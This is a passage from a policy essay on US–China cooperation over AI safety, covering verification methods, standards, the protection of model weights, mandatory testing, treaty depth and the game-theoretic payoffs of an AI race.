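Verification methods check an existing claim, such as a developer's claim to have trained a model on a particular data set. Checking that claim reveals less than working out from scratch what the data were. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let others fly over their territory using only certified sensors of an agreed resolution. Partners in AI verification could likewise agree in advance on what a method would reveal.

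The two remaining risks are that engineers may need detailed knowledge of each other's chips and that a partner could build in a secret way to fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest using methods that work with any chip, developing them openly, and rewarding anyone who finds a flaw. Each side would also trust a method more if it had helped develop it, as with any shared monitoring device.

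Infrastructure includes shared computing clusters and software. A partner could tamper with a cluster meant for safety experiments or use it to train a dangerous model, but the other partners would be more likely to notice misuse there than in that partner's own data centres. Sharing some software, such as the British and Singaporean platforms for running tests, probably reveals few secrets.

Evaluations are riskier partly because a developer could use a precise test of a dangerous ability as a target when building that ability. Joint testing may also give a rival access to the model itself. Tests for false or biased answers avoid most of these problems. The ratings are for partners that might use what they learn against each other, so they apply less to allies such as Britain and the United States.

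Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are easier areas for rivals to cooperate on, without ruling out the other two areas they consider. They rated the areas by judgement rather than measurement, and deliberately left out the benefits. Protocols are safe partly because they add little new knowledge. Verification research is a stronger choice overall, because it carries only slightly more risk and can produce methods that a compute cap or a pause would need.

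Past cooperation on nuclear safety supports the emphasis on simple subjects. According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding studied American cooperation with the Soviet Union, Russia and China and found that partners need more trust when the technology is complex, because each side risks exposing sensitive information. Early Permissive Action Links were simple enough for the Americans to explain without giving away weapons secrets.

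The Singapore Consensus also says that rivals share an interest in some safety research, including evaluations, verification and risk-management standards. It compares them to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for customers but work together on aviation safety. The contributors include people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Huawei and ByteDance, so the idea has some support in companies on both sides. But the two documents are not independent, because Ben Bucknall and Yoshua Bengio worked on both.

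Safety research can also be useful without an agreement. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) points out that research by one country can make every country's practices safer, and that joint research might succeed even if other initiatives fail. As a first step, the paper recommends bringing Chinese experts into existing international forums on AI safety.

### Standards and model weights

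States write a standard together, but each then has to make its own companies follow it. Enforcement is easy in Barrett's coordination category because countries benefit from matching one another. But a safety standard that slows companies down gives each country a reason to let its own companies ignore it.

The form of the standard can make cheating easier or harder. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes international efforts to stop oil tankers from polluting the sea. From 1954 to 1978, governments limited how much oil a ship could discharge, and ships often discharged many times the legal amount. Governments then agreed to require separate tanks for ballast water, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive. Port officials could bar or detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which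 cost its operator about $20,000 a day.

An AI standard could work in a similar way. A rule that companies must install approved monitoring equipment, or show test results before selling a model, would be easier to check than a general duty to develop AI carefully. Governments could keep uncertified models out of their markets. But a market ban would put little pressure on a company or army that built a model only for its own use.

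Countries can also use standards to compete with rivals. Bucknall and colleagues note that world trade rules require countries to use international standards, which has helped China make foreign firms operating there follow telecommunications standards that favour Chinese companies. They consider such misuse an exception, but a government might still suspect that a rival's AI safety proposal was meant to protect the rival's own industry.

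Protecting model weights is harder because a thief needs only one copy. Suppose ten companies hold equally dangerous models, and each has a 95% chance of keeping its weights safe for a year. If the risks are independent, the chance that no company loses its weights is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If nine of the companies improved to 99% but the tenth dropped to 50%, that chance would fall to about 46%.

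States could share ways of protecting model weights without sharing the weights. Bucknall and colleagues suggest joint work on encryption, specifications for secure hardware, and methods that let outsiders check a company's security without seeing its secrets. Countries have developed common encryption standards while keeping the details of their own systems confidential. But partners would have to avoid revealing weaknesses in their own systems.

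The governments writing security standards for AI companies are also among those most able to steal from the companies. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) opposes the view that a country should hurry to build artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches the best human experts at every kind of mental work. It argues that no quick fix could make AI companies secure against the strongest states, and that theft makes a lasting lead harder to get. A country that is behind may therefore not want its rival's security to improve. The United States and China could still agree on standards to keep criminals and terrorists out.

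Even perfect protection against theft would not stop a company from publishing its own weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that models with public weights are 3 to 12 months behind the frontier. States that wanted to keep a dangerous ability from spreading would therefore also have to agree to ban the release of weights for models that had it. A breach would be obvious at once but impossible to undo.

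### Rules that stop short of a ban

Governments have many options between a joint test and a ban. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest mandatory safety testing and monitoring for dangerous abilities, which would restrict how companies develop AI without limiting how capable it becomes. They also recommend joint work on preventing misuse, helping society adapt to advanced AI, and building the infrastructure that AI agents will need. Most of these are joint projects whose partners could tolerate some free riding.

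Mandatory testing is a mild form of restraint, since each government has to stop its companies from skipping the tests. If tests were required only before a public release, other countries would know when a model came out and could ask for the results. A company that kept its best model for internal use would be much harder to check, and it might be using that model to help build the next one.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that safety research depends on someone being able to hold back development. Much of the research measures how dangerous a model is, which has limited value if nobody can stop development when a model proves dangerous. A race would also leave less time for the research. If it doubled the speed of development, researchers would have half as long to study models at each level of ability before better ones replaced them.

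The AI safety institutes have set up testing but have no rule for acting on the results. They could add one gradually, for example by agreeing that a certain result should delay a model's release until a second institute has repeated the test.

### Whether joint work leads to restraint

Supporters of joint projects hope that working together will build the trust needed for later restraint. The 1988 nuclear experiment is their best example, because the two governments ratified a limit on nuclear tests two years later. The gradual route in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* also begins with joint work.

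Sceptics worry that governments will settle for easy agreements and put off the hard ones. The main evidence comes from Downs and colleagues. Other scholars had found that states usually keep their treaties without any threat of punishment, and had concluded that enforcement matters little. Downs and colleagues accepted the finding but thought it mostly reflected which treaties states choose to sign.

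"Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?" likens reports of high treaty compliance to a school board member's report that concert mistakes did not increase after a cut to the music budget. The orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. The difficulty of the pieces corresponds to a treaty's depth, meaning how much states must change their behaviour compared with having no treaty.

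A model of trade shows why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Without an agreement, two countries charge each other tariffs of 100%. A promise to cut them by 5% holds if cheating would bring two periods of punishment. A deeper cut makes cheating more tempting, so it needs a longer punishment. Even a threat to end cooperation forever can support a cut of only about 37%.

The history of arms control is partly consistent with this. The SALT II agreement of 1979 let each side increase its nuclear weapons by 50% to 70%, close to what both were already planning. The INF Treaty and START, the 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, required real reductions. But the Soviet political system was changing so much by then that Downs and colleagues doubt how much the treaties themselves changed behaviour.

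By this measure, most existing cooperation on AI is shallow. The British and American institutes would probably test models even without a network, and the United States had already promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons before it agreed with China to do so. The good record of such agreements is therefore poor evidence that states would keep to a compute cap. The MIRI treaty would be extremely deep, since several existing models took more computing to train than it would allow.

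This does not show that shallow agreements replace deeper ones. Downs and colleagues expect cooperation on arms, trade and the environment to begin with agreements that need little enforcement. World trade rules deepened over several decades, and their enforcement grew stronger. Before 1995, a country accused of breaking the rules could block the case against it, and members had authorised sanctions only once. The World Trade Organization then made permission to retaliate automatic unless every member objected.

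The strongest evidence that easy agreements can do harm comes from cases where governments treated them as solutions. A plan to protect the Mediterranean won wide support because it left out meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution increased. After the Biological Weapons Convention, Western governments cut back the intelligence work that might have uncovered the Soviet biological weapons programme. An AI testing network could have a similar effect if politicians cited it as proof that they had dealt with the danger. But nobody can show that they would have agreed to anything stricter without the network.

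Deeper agreements are also not always better. *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* models efforts such as slowing climate change, and finds that broad, shallow, short-lived agreements can leave everyone better off than narrow, deep ones. Every tonne of emissions avoided is useful, but a shallow limit on AI training would be less useful if one oversized model could cause a catastrophe.

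States could instead start with a small group that wants a strong agreement and let others in later. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that founders can get deeper cooperation this way than by admitting everyone at once. Britain and its allies could do this with testing standards. This approach would not work for a compute cap, which needs both the United States and China from the start.

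A joint project's results seem to matter more than the goodwill it creates. The United States and Russia have been partners in the ITER fusion project since 2006, but New START's limits on their nuclear arsenals expired in February 2026. The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment gave the United States and the Soviet Union a way to measure the nuclear explosions that their treaty limited. If American and Chinese engineers built a reliable way to measure the computing used in a training run, a future cap on it would be easier to negotiate even if relations were no better.

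How much trust can achieve also depends on what each government thinks it would gain by racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum compare the view of those who favour a race with their own:

| Outcome for a state | Payoff according to supporters of a race | Payoff according to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum |
|---|---|---|
| Both states hold back | 3 | 5 |
| It races and its rival holds back | 4 | 3 |
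| Both states race | 2 | 1 |
| It holds back and its rival races | 0 | 0 |

If the supporters of a race are right, a state does better by racing whatever its rival does, so greater trust would only make the rival easier to exploit. With the other payoffs, a state should hold back if it expects its rival to do the same. If the rival holds back with probability p, holding back is worth 5p on average and racing is worth 3p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when p is more than one third. The numbers are meant only to rank the outcomes, so the exact threshold means little, but the calculation shows how a joint project could prevent a race by making each side more confident that the other would hold back.

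Joint research might also change the payoffs. A government would have less reason to race if it learned from its own scientists, working with its rival's, that advanced AI was hard to control. But Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the value of mutual restraint from 3 to 5 partly because they expect cooperation to reduce the dangers, which assumes that cooperation would work.

They also want verification and penalties, and expect the penalties would have to be very strong and apply even to small breaches. Downs and colleagues' trade model helps explain why that is difficult. A country that cheats on tariffs still has to trade with its partners afterwards, so they can punish it. A state that used a secret training run to gain a decisive lead in AI might have nothing to fear from later punishment, so the others would have to act within Gan's response window.
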